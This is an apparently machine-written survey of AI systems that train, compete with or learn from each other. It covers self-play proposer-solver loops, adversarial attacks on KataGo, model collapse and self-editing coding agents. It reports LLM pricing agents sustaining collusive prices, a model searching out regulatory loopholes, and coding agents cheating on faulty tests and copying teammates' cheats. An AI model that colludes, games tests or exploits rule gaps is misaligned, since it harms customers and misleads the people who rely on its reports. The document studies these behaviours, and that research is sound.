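Many loops have no Python interpreter or proof checker to provide correct answers. A well-known example is R-Zero, which alternates between training a proposer and training a solver on the proposer's questions. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero's performance typically levels off or gets worse after about three rounds. Its own method kept performance rising for five rounds by pushing the questions to differ across rounds and in the skills they require.

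The solver's progress can destabilise such a loop. *DARC* (2026) proves this for a toy model in which the proposer aims for questions at the edge of the solver's ability. If the solver improves enough that the questions fall below that edge, updating the proposer in the direction that used to raise its reward now lowers it. When the researchers reproduced R-Zero, later proposers didn't consistently write harder questions, and later solvers weren't consistently better. That pattern fits the theorem, but wrong labels could also produce it.

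*Learning What to Practice* (2026) gives direct evidence that labels get worse. It labels each generated question by a vote over twelve of the solver's answers. Under free exploration, the share of correct labels fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. Harder questions may account for some of this fall, but a solver trained with a memory of past error causes got 72% on the same fifth-round questions, so the training method also mattered. The full method uses this memory and adds a filter based on the solver's confidence. Its average on mathematics benchmarks peaked at 72.3% in the fifth round and slipped to 71.4% by the seventh, while free exploration peaked in the third. The full method therefore seems to have delayed the decline but not prevented it.

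*Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) reports a loop that improved for over 250 steps, compared with 45 solver steps in the original R-Zero report. But these figures are the lengths of separate experiments, so they don't show that R-Zero would have failed at step 250 under the same conditions.

*False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked errors in a system where a proposer turns documents into questions with answers, and a solver learns to find those answers by searching. After training, a stronger AI model checked the answers against the documents. The share of comparisons in which proposer and solver agreed on the same wrong answer rose from 0.4% in the first round to 6.1% in the third for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 0.3% to 8.8% for a larger one. Agreement between proposer and solver also rose.

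They tried two remedies. The first was a gate that used the same model to answer each question three times with the document and three times without it, and admitted the question only if the two majority answers matched. This reduced false agreement only to 5.7% and 7.2%. For the second, they split the documents into two groups, trained a separate solver on each, and had each solver score the proposer only on questions from the group that solver hadn't seen. False agreement fell to 3.0% and 3.7%, and average benchmark accuracy rose by more than 8 points over the ordinary loop, compared with less than 1 point for the gate.

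Training the scoring solver on separate documents mattered more than adding an extra model. When the scoring solver had trained on the same documents, false agreement was about as high as in the ordinary loop. A solver that has learned a wrong answer from one question can repeat it on the next question from that document, and the proposer then receives credit for the repetition.

### Does the reward or the filter decide stability?

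Pu and colleagues conclude that the data filter determines whether self-play is stable, and that researchers have spent too much effort on rewards. Their coding results support a narrower claim, that when a proposer can write tasks without a definite answer, none of the rewards they tested could make up for the lack of a filter.

However, they tested few proposer rewards, and all of them were highest for tasks that the solver never solves. The reward in *Absolute Zero* is zero for those tasks, but no run tested it without a gate. That reward probably wouldn't be enough alone, given the coin-toss example, but it might prevent the worst case. The experiment also used only one small model, for at most 700 steps.

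Chen and colleagues found that a gate had little effect and a change to the reward had a large one. This does not directly contradict *Survive or Collapse*, because their gate relied on the model to check itself, while the one in *Survive or Collapse* ran the program. A gate that makes the same errors as the rest of the loop lets those errors through. Their results show that rewards matter a good deal when no reliable gate is available.

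The choice of reward also matters when a reliable check screens out invalid problems. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, trained a model to turn practical planning problems into equations. The proposer gets no reward for an invalid problem, and conventional optimisation software computes the correct answer to each valid one. The reward for a valid problem depends on its structure, such as how many constraints share variables. Results were worse with a simple pass-or-fail reward or one based on the solver's success rate. Because the validity check is part of the reward in this design, validity checks and rewards can't always be treated as rival explanations.

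The studies disagree mostly because they measure different things. Pu and colleagues test whether a loop destroys abilities the model already had, and the validity of the data seems to matter most for that. The theorem-proving experiments measure how much a loop can improve the model when every proof is checked, and the proposer's reward makes a modest but useful difference there.

The claim that a strict gate is enough under any reward remains doubtful. The competition problems in the majority-vote experiments would probably pass a validity test, yet training on them still collapsed. In the most stable case, collapse took about 1,000 steps, longer than any run in *Survive or Collapse*. A solver rewarded only for agreement can settle on a wrong answer even when the gate ensures that the problem has a correct one.

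## What happens when agents learn by playing or trading against each other?

When two agents compete, each gives the other a problem to solve, so nobody has to write tasks or label answers. As one agent improves, the other needs more skill to beat it, and ideally both keep getting better. But each agent's score depends on its current opponent, so an agent can have a high or steady win rate without making progress.

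### How competition can stop producing progress

Researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s while working on coevolution, a method in which two populations of programs compete, and slightly altered copies of each side's winners compete in the next round. Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack warned in 1998 that one side may collapse or both may stop improving. Richard Watson and Pollack later studied such failures in games where each player is just one or two numbers.

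The simplest failure is cycling. If each new rock-paper-scissors player learns only to beat the previous one, play goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new player always beats its predecessor but always loses to the player before that, so even after a thousand rounds the latest player is no better overall than the first.

Competition can also stop pushing either side to improve. Suppose each player is a number and the higher number wins. If one population ranges from 80 to 90 and the other from 10 to 20, the first wins every game. All players within a population then get the same score, so selection can't favour the stronger ones. The problem is milder in rock-paper-scissors, where a player whose opponents all play rock gains nothing from knowing how to beat scissors and may lose that ability.

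In another failure, which Ficici and Pollack called a mediocre stable state, both sides stop improving while they are still weak. Suppose that players can change their number by only 1 at a time, and that strength doesn't rise steadily with the number. A 3 has strength 5, a 2 or a 4 has strength 4, and a 9 has strength 10. Two players at 3 draw every game. If either moves to 2 or 4, it loses, so both stay at 3, although a 9 would beat them. Two excellent players would also draw every game, so an observer can't tell from the results whether the players are excellent or mediocre.

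*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) traces many of these failures to the lack of a stable reference that also keeps improving. In rock-paper-scissors, even testing agents against one fixed opponent of each type would reveal the cycle.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go is a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, and it plays better when it examines more positions before each move.

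Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. The first adversary trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go.

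The researchers patched KataGo to block this trick and trained a second adversary. It got KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group, which KataGo failed to predict. This adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than the best humans. It still won 72% of games against the unpatched version examining 10 million positions per move.

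Human amateurs beat both adversaries, both adversaries beat KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs and professionals, as in rock-paper-scissors. Earlier work had argued that such cycles become rarer as players get stronger, and idealised versions of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. KataGo's results show that real self-play can produce superhuman strength without coming close to such an equilibrium.

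Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which was to start a small share of its self-play games from positions typical of the ring attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, because some people suspected that KataGo's network judged groups by local patterns that fail on large rings.

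The table shows how often newly trained adversaries beat each program when it examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Repair | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries used variants of the ring attack. The programs differ in strength, so we can't rank the repairs by these percentages, but none of the repairs removed a weakness that people can easily teach a novice to avoid. Another adversary found a new weakness, getting a December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

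The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo won most of its games against every earlier adversary. A new adversary, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack but not against an attacker who adapts.

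The transformer result makes the type of network an unlikely cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that plays only copies of itself may settle on a way of judging groups that succeeds against those copies but fails against other opponents, as in the mediocre stable state. They didn't train an equally strong program another way to test this.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) suggests that the problem isn't limited to Go. It tested self-play agents in poker and other games by removing some of their available moves. In one family of poker games, a trained attacker's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2-fold in a version with 50 states to 4.8-fold in one with 5,531. Longer training did not help the agents recover. This is weaker evidence about self-play than the Go results, because an ordinary opponent can't take away legal moves.

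### Private conventions

Agents that need to understand each other can fail in a different way. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained pairs of agents to negotiate in English over how to divide books, hats and balls, which each agent valued differently. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiations, then learned from the value of the deals they reached. When both agents learned from the deals, their language drifted away from human English.

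Agents rewarded only for the deal they reach have no reason to keep to English. If both agents swap the words "hat" and "ball", they reach the same deals. With three object names, there are six ways to match names to objects. Only one is English, but all six work equally well as long as both agents use the same one.

Lewis and colleagues kept one agent fixed after its training on human dialogues and trained only the other. If the fixed agent uses "hat" for hats, a partner that uses the word for something else gets worse deals, so training now rewards keeping the English meanings. They also alternated training on deals with further training on human dialogues, which directly penalises departures from human language. However, the learner can exploit the weaknesses of a fixed partner, as the Go adversaries did.

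### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Two programs in a market can settle on a convention that benefits both at their customers' expense. The runaway book prices on Amazon came from fixed rules, but *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied programs that learn their own rules.

They simulated two firms selling similar products. Each firm's program could choose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' prices from the previous period. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 combinations of situation and price. For each combination, the program kept an estimate Q of the long-run profit, and updated it after each use:

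new Q = (1 − α) · Q + α · (π + δ · Q′)

Here π is the profit just earned, Q′ is the highest estimate available in the next situation, and α is the weight on new experience. δ, set at 0.95, is the value of profit one period later relative to profit now. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly often chose the price with the highest Q. They could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate.

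Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 when the firms earn the competitive profit, which is what they would earn at the Nash equilibrium of a single period. It is 1 under perfect collusion, when they earn the monopoly profit, the most they could earn together. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, average Δ ranged from 0.7 to 0.9.

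High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program that never learned to compete might also charge too much. Economists look for a system of rewards and punishments, and these programs developed one. When one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

An example with invented numbers shows why this deters price cuts. Each firm earns 10 per period at high prices. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 15 once, then 6 in each of the next three periods, and then 10 again. It gains 5 from the cut, but with δ = 0.95 the punishment costs it 4 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) ≈ 10.8, so the cut doesn't pay. With δ = 0.35, the punishment costs only about 2.0, so the firm profits from cutting its price.

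The simulation results fit the same logic. Δ fell to 16% when δ was 0.35, and it was also low when the programs had no memory and so couldn't punish anyone. Δ declined as the number of competitors grew, although three or four firms still colluded substantially. When another competitor entered and left the market at random, Δ fell below 60%.

One serious objection to applying these results to real markets is that the programs take a long time to train. With settings in the middle of the tested range, they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. If prices changed every five minutes, that would take about eight years. Profits began to rise well before the programs settled, but a firm would still lose money during the long period of random experiments.

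Firms could train their programs in simulation first, but what a program learns depends on the partner it trains with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, Δ dropped from 85% to about 20% because the programs had learned private conventions, much like the negotiators. The earlier training still helped them learn to collude again in less than a tenth of the original time, though at a somewhat lower level.

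The other objection is that the market was unrealistic. Demand was simple and stable, and both firms used the same learning method. Calvano and colleagues varied many of these features, but mostly one at a time. They also left open how a program should respond when it can't tell whether a rival cut its price to win customers or because its costs fell.

### Language models as pricing agents

The objection about training time is much weaker for language models, because they can set prices without any practice in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set each firm's prices in a similar market for 300 periods. Before choosing a price, each agent saw up to 100 periods of market history and the notes it had written in the previous period. The models' parameters never changed, so the agents adapted only through the history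 and their notes.

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned collusion. The first included an instruction to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The second included an instruction to consider risky or aggressive strategies, and a note that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits came close to the monopoly level under the first set, and work out to a Δ of about 55% under the second.

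The agents' notes help explain the difference. Agents given the first instructions mentioned avoiding a price war more often. To test whether such notes affect prices, the researchers went back to early periods of the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and reran the next decision. The agents then set substantially higher prices. This result is stronger evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

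In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first set of instructions with GPT-5.2. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, which gives

Δ = (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) ≈ 43%

The tendency therefore persisted in a much more capable model, but its profits were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's under the same instructions. Two models are too few to show whether this is a trend.

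The agents also kept prices high when demand was noisy, when one firm had a better product and when the two firms used different instructions. In that last case, the agent with the more aggressive instructions earned more than its rival. Telling agents to value early profits more than later ones made almost no difference, although in theory it should make price cuts more attractive. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents choosing how much of several goods to produce also cooperated, but by dividing the market between them.

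These markets are simulated, so they don't show how often such agents collude in practice. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, which makes it more urgent to find out. Asking a model whether it would help sellers collude isn't a reliable check. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, it answered that it wouldn't, even though the GPT-4 agents kept prices high without being instructed to.

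### An arms race over rules

A system that looks for gaps in rules can also compete with one that closes them. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated environments whose rules contained such gaps. They based 32 on real regulations that had later been amended to close loopholes, and removed those amendments. They planted loopholes in another 20, and moved the planted loopholes to fictional worlds in the last 20.

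A 30-billion-parameter model read the rules and wrote plans to score as highly as possible. It had no instructions to look for loopholes. A second, frozen model translated each plan into actions and calculated the result. When a plan exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch and added it to the rules for the next round.

A plan that broke a patch received no reward. Any other valid plan received a reward between 0 and 1 based on its rank among the current attempts, plus a bonus of 0.5, or of 1 if it beat the best score so far. The rewards therefore always favoured finding a better plan that the patches still allowed.

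In the airline environment, for example, the model earned points for reaching a destination cheaply. One of its plans was to book a connecting flight that cost less than the direct one, get off at the connection, and carry only hand luggage so that no suitcase travelled on. This plan touched on nine of the ten practices that the airline's real amendments targeted.

Across the 32 historical environments, the trained model found 61.25% of the loopholes that real amendments had closed. The untrained model found 53.75% with the same number of sampled plans. Much of this ability was therefore present before training, perhaps partly because these well-known cases appeared in the model's pretraining data. On the planted loopholes, the trained model did no better than the best untrained method, and in the fictional worlds it did clearly worse.

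Liu and colleagues extended five historical environments from 10 rounds to 100. Scores mostly peaked early, but the model kept finding loopholes. Many patches banned a plan's wording but left the loophole open, so later plans often used the same trick in language that looked more compliant. Larger scoring penalties delayed the discovery of the first loophole but had little effect on the total number found. When asked to review its own plans, the trained model flagged only 37% of the loopholes.

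The experiment is described as coevolution between loopholes and patches, but only the model searching for loopholes learned. Patches accumulated, but the system that wrote them never got better at writing them. The experiment shows that a fixed way of patching can fail to keep up with a learning opponent. It doesn't show that patching fails when the patcher also learns, or when legal experts rewrite the underlying rule.

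### Training against a population of opponents

The standard remedy for cycling and forgetting is to train against many opponents, including old ones. The best-known example is AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top rank of human players in the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Its training league kept frozen copies of earlier agents, and the main agents played more often against opponents that still beat them than against those they had mastered. The league also included agents called exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses in the others.

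Rock-paper-scissors shows why it helps to train against old opponents. Suppose 40% of past players chose rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. Paper now wins 40% of its games and loses 30%, a much smaller advantage than it has when every opponent plays rock. That advantage disappears as more players choose paper. If each new player learns the best reply to all past players, the three moves approach equal shares, which is the equilibrium. But the latest player still chooses a single move, and anyone who knows that move can beat it. The safe strategy is to pick a past player at random each game and play its move.

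An average win rate can hide a weakness against one rare opponent. *The challenge of accurate evaluation* describes Pareto-coevolution, which treats results against different opponents as separate goals. One strategy replaces another only if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. In rock-paper-scissors, this rule keeps all three moves.

In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a language model wrote programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. Evolving the programs against a growing history of opponents made them more robust, and separate runs arrived at similar strategies. Because the contest takes place on an artificial machine, the results are weaker evidence about open-ended settings.

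Training against a population of opponents protects an agent only against the kinds of opponents in that population. In the nine-round Go experiment, KataGo's training data included games against all the earlier adversaries. It could still beat them, but it lost to new ones. Tseng and colleagues consider larger and more varied populations promising, but adding variety takes a lot of computing power, because finding new attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. They did not test a full league like AlphaStar's.

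Training in a league also leaves each program's objective unchanged. In Go and StarCraft, a program that beats every possible opponent has done what its developers wanted. Pricing programs that meet many partners might find it harder to form private conventions, but they would still learn only from profit. If the whole population learned to punish price cuts, a new member would learn to keep its prices high.

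## What happens when models learn from each other's outputs?

A model can change another model by producing text or images that end up in the other's training data, even if it never grades that model, sets it problems or competes with it. When models repeatedly learn from each other's outputs in this way, rare material is gradually lost. If some process also selects which outputs are learned from, the repeated training optimises for whatever that process favours, even if nobody intended it as a reward.

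### Model collapse

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models get steadily worse when they are trained repeatedly on their own outputs, and called this model collapse. After nine generations, one of their language models responded to a prompt about church architecture by listing jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

A bell curve is enough to show the mechanism. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 numbers from that one, and repeat. The best-fitting variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, which always lies at least as close to the sample as the true mean does. Each fit therefore comes out slightly too narrow, and the expected variance falls by 1% a round. After 100 rounds it is

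0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of the original. A typical run does worse, with a median of about 13%, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow hold up the average. Correcting the formula for the 1% bias keeps the average constant, but the median still falls to about 36%. Repeated sampling is therefore enough to cause collapse.

When models learn from each other's outputs, rare material disappears first. A phrase that appears in one in 1,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. A model that learns only from a sample without the phrase is unlikely to produce it, so the phrase is unlikely to reappear in later samples.

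### Does keeping the real data prevent collapse?

In the bell-curve example, each round throws away all earlier data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the original data and adding the new outputs to it. Estimating an average shows why this helps. Let θₜ be the estimate after round t and eₜ the sampling error in that round's batch. If each batch replaces the last, then

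θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + eₜ

The errors add up, and after 100 rounds the variance of the error is 100 times what it was after the first. If equal batches accumulate instead, the newest is only 1/t of the data, and

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + eₜ/t

The variance is now its first value multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) cites a claim that this limit holds for all models.

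A bounded error can still be a poor result. After 100 rounds the model has 100 times its original data. If all of it were real, the variance would have fallen to a hundredth of its original value instead of rising by 64%. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) compares a model's error with that of a model trained on the same amount of real data, and defines collapse as the ratio growing without limit. In this example the ratio is about 160 after 100 rounds and still growing.

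By 2026 researchers largely agreed that training on synthetic data alone leads to collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls inevitable. The disagreement is about mixtures of real and synthetic data. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) collects results that range from serious harm from a small synthetic share to no collapse, and in some settings synthetic data helped. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that more human data is needed than earlier work implied. So the reply to Shumailov holds in principle, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much real data a large model needs.

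### Two models that share their outputs

Most of this work concerns a single model whose successors train on its outputs. Vu and colleagues studied what happens when models also train on each other's outputs, which may happen when developers collect training text from the web. They gave one small language model a private set of science questions and another a private set of school mathematics problems, and gave both the same public books. In each of 15 rounds, both models added generated text to a shared pool, and each then trained on a mixture of its original data and the pool.

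The table shows the prediction error of two models with a billion parameters. Lower is better.

| Model and test | Start | No generated data | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

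When half the data was model-generated, each model improved on the other's subject and lost almost nothing on its own. Without real data, the mathematics model got much worse at mathematics. The experiment probably overstates how much knowledge would pass between models through the web, because each model generated its text from prompts in its private data, which made the pool rich in what the other model lacked.

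The models also became more alike. Vu and colleagues represented the meaning of each output as a vector and measured the similarity between the two models' vectors, where 1 means the same direction. On the science questions, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the data was generated, and fell to 0.70 when none was. Some of this convergence may be harmless, since two models that both learn the right answer will respond similarly. But similarity also rose on the public books, from 0.50 to 0.64, compared with 0.59 without any exchange.

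When models learn from each other's outputs, the same process can transfer knowledge and erase differences between them. Suppose one model estimates a quantity as 10 from its own data, and another estimates it as 20. If each trains half on its own data and half on their pooled outputs, their estimates move to 12.5 and 17.5 and stay there. If they train only on the pooled outputs, both move to 15. In either case, both estimates improve if the true value is 15, but if it is 10, the first model moves away from the correct answer.

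### Who learns from whom?

Wu and colleagues ask which models collapse when many of them exchange data. They draw an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's outputs. Real data and models that never update count as stable sources. A model that learns is unanchored if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source. For linear regression and a broader class of statistical models, they prove that a model collapses if it is unanchored or if a chain of arrows leads to it from an unanchored model. All other models are safe, including one that trains only on synthetic data from a safe model.

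This means a model can collapse even if most of its data are real. In one of their examples, three models train only on each other, and a fourth trains on real data plus the outputs of one of the three. The fourth also collapses, however large its share of real data, as long as that share stays at least a fixed amount below 100%. In another example, a frozen teacher supplies data to four students, directly and through each other, and none collapses. If the teacher then starts to learn from a student whose only source is the teacher, those two become unanchored and all five models collapse, even though one of the students also receives real data.

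The theorem describes what happens in the limit of endless retraining, and the damage can take a long time to appear. Suppose that 10% of a model's data come from a model that trains only on itself. If one round's sampling error has a variance of 1, the self-trained model's error variance after t rounds is about t, and the mixed model's is about

1 + 0.1² · t

It takes 100 rounds to double. That hardly matters for a product that gets one new version a year, but an automated loop could run 100 rounds quickly.

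The two-model experiment fits the theorem. Both models kept their abilities when they reused real data in every round, but the mathematics model deteriorated when neither did.

### When something selects what gets copied

Copying without selection has no preferred direction. If 10% of a model's images are in a certain style, then on average 10% of its successor's will be too, although chance may eventually eliminate the style or let it take over. Now suppose that users see two images at a time and keep one for retraining, always choosing the style if either image has it. The style loses only if both images lack it, so its share p becomes

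p′ = 1 − (1 − p)²

The style's share rises from 10% to 19%, 34%, 57%, 81% and 97% over five rounds. A weaker preference produces the same result more slowly. If users pick the style only 60% of the time when they have a choice, its share takes 12 rounds to pass 50%.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a general version. In their model, users choose among K outputs, and the chance that they choose output x is proportional to e^(r(x)), where r(x) measures how much they like it. When K is large, t rounds of selection and retraining turn the original probabilities p₀ into

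pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x))

Reinforcement learning with reward r and a KL penalty of weight 1/t gives exactly the same result. The average reward rises toward the highest value the original model could reach, and differences in reward disappear. The choices alone optimise the reward, so nobody has to write it down or compute a score. If r is 1 for a model's majority answer and 0 for every other, one round gives the formula that He, Zuo and colleagues derived for majority voting with β = 1. The proof assumes each model reproduces its training data perfectly, so the result holds only roughly for real models.

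Mixing in real data limits the effect without removing it. If half of every training set consists of original images, and 10% of those are in the favoured style, the style's share settles at about 32% instead of approaching 100%. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that the model stays within a bounded distance of the real data but ends up with a higher average reward than the real data.

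The selector can also be a model. Ferbach and colleagues mention LAION-Aesthetics, an image collection that includes AI-generated pictures selected by a reward model trained on human ratings. Retraining on such a collection optimises against a fixed proxy, much like training on a judge's scores, so Goodhart's law applies. Because the penalty weight is 1/t, the optimisation also gets stronger every round without anyone changing a setting. In experiments on small images, selecting by a classifier's confidence amplified the classifier's biases.

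If the selector retrains on the outputs it selected, its preferences can change too, as the toy judge's did. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a similar case, where users' tastes change along with the model, and identifies drifting preferences and a loss of diversity as the main risks. The paper covers human preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about a selector that is a model.

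### Agents that copy a shortcut

Models can influence each other without retraining, because a language model adapts to what it reads while it works. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a November preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested this on teams of coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could open a file containing their teammates' earlier code, which a program had labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

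Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison appears to come from teams whose records filled up naturally, so the agents that saw a cheat were not chosen at random. A team with a cheat in its record had already produced one, perhaps because its problem made cheating easy. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Vaid planted the records. For the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%. That increase of 52 percentage points is still large, but smaller than the 90-point difference in the first comparison.

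The effect varied between models. After one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's rate of cheating rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Imitation also can't explain the first cheats. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, but 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, before they had any code to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

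Agents seem to copy a cheat in the record both because its acceptance suggests that cheating is allowed and because it shows them how to pass. When a note in the record explained that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the cheat's status had some influence. But even rejected code shows agents how to pass the test. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read them cheated anyway.

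Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. The cheating didn't carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It lasted longer within a single conversation, where agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

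A second randomised experiment found a much smaller average effect. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 420 teams similar impossible tasks and added a scripted teammate. The cheating rate was 62.9% when the teammate stayed silent, 66.2% when it admitted to cheating and 55.7% when it described an honest response. The effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 78% with the silent teammate, 98% after the confession and 45% after the honest message. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and never read the message.

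Differences in design could explain much of the gap. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, every agent had a different problem, so the confession contained an excuse and a general method but no code to copy. It also came after each agent's first test run, by which time 86% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had already cheated. Both experiments show that some models are much easier to influence than others, but neither gives a general rate at which shortcuts spread.

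Retraining on accepted work would add selection to this imitation. Correct code fails a faulty test, so nearly all the code accepted on problems with faulty tests would be cheats. The 33% of agents that cheated in the first round would therefore supply nearly all of the next training set for those problems. The damage would depend on how many problems have faulty tests, and Vaid leaves open whether a model trained on this data would keep cheating elsewhere.

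## What happens when AI agents rewrite and retrain other agents?

An AI agent that can write code can also edit the software another agent runs on, or train another model. In published experiments, such agents have raised test scores, sometimes by making real improvements and sometimes by interfering with the test. People chose the tests in all of these experiments, so most of the experiments are closer to a single optimiser facing a fixed score than to a writer and judge that retrain each other.

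### An agent that edits its own code

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Real AI systems can't produce such proofs, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started from one coding agent, which consisted of a frozen language model and a short program that let it run commands and edit files. Each round of the search has five steps:

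1. The search picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A fixed procedure turns the parent's test logs into a proposal for one new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

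The search is more likely to pick parents with high scores and few children. Suppose, as a simplification, that it divides each agent's score by one more than its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.1, while one that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.3 and is three times as likely to be picked. This leaves room for changes that help only later. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents.

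After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. The new agents could edit parts of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and they made several attempts at a task and picked the best. When the original agent did all the editing, progress soon tapered off. Progress also suffered when the search kept only the latest version, because one bad edit then held back all later versions.

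On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose by 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks that guided the search and by 16.5 on the full benchmark. Most of the gain was therefore real, but some came from luck or from overfitting to those 50 tasks, which is expected when a search picks the best of many variants by a noisy score.

### An editor that can edit itself

The procedure that turned test logs into proposals was written for coding and stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made it editable too. The system combines a task agent, which does the job, with a meta agent, which can rewrite both agents. The first meta agent's only instruction was to modify any part of the code.

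The search ran on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. Across five runs, median accuracy on new papers rose from 0 to 71%, compared with 63% for a hand-built reviewer. The first agent scored 0 only because it didn't give its answers in the required format. The robot score rose from 0.06 to 0.37. Once people had adapted the older system's fixed procedure to each task, the difference between it and the new system wasn't statistically significant.

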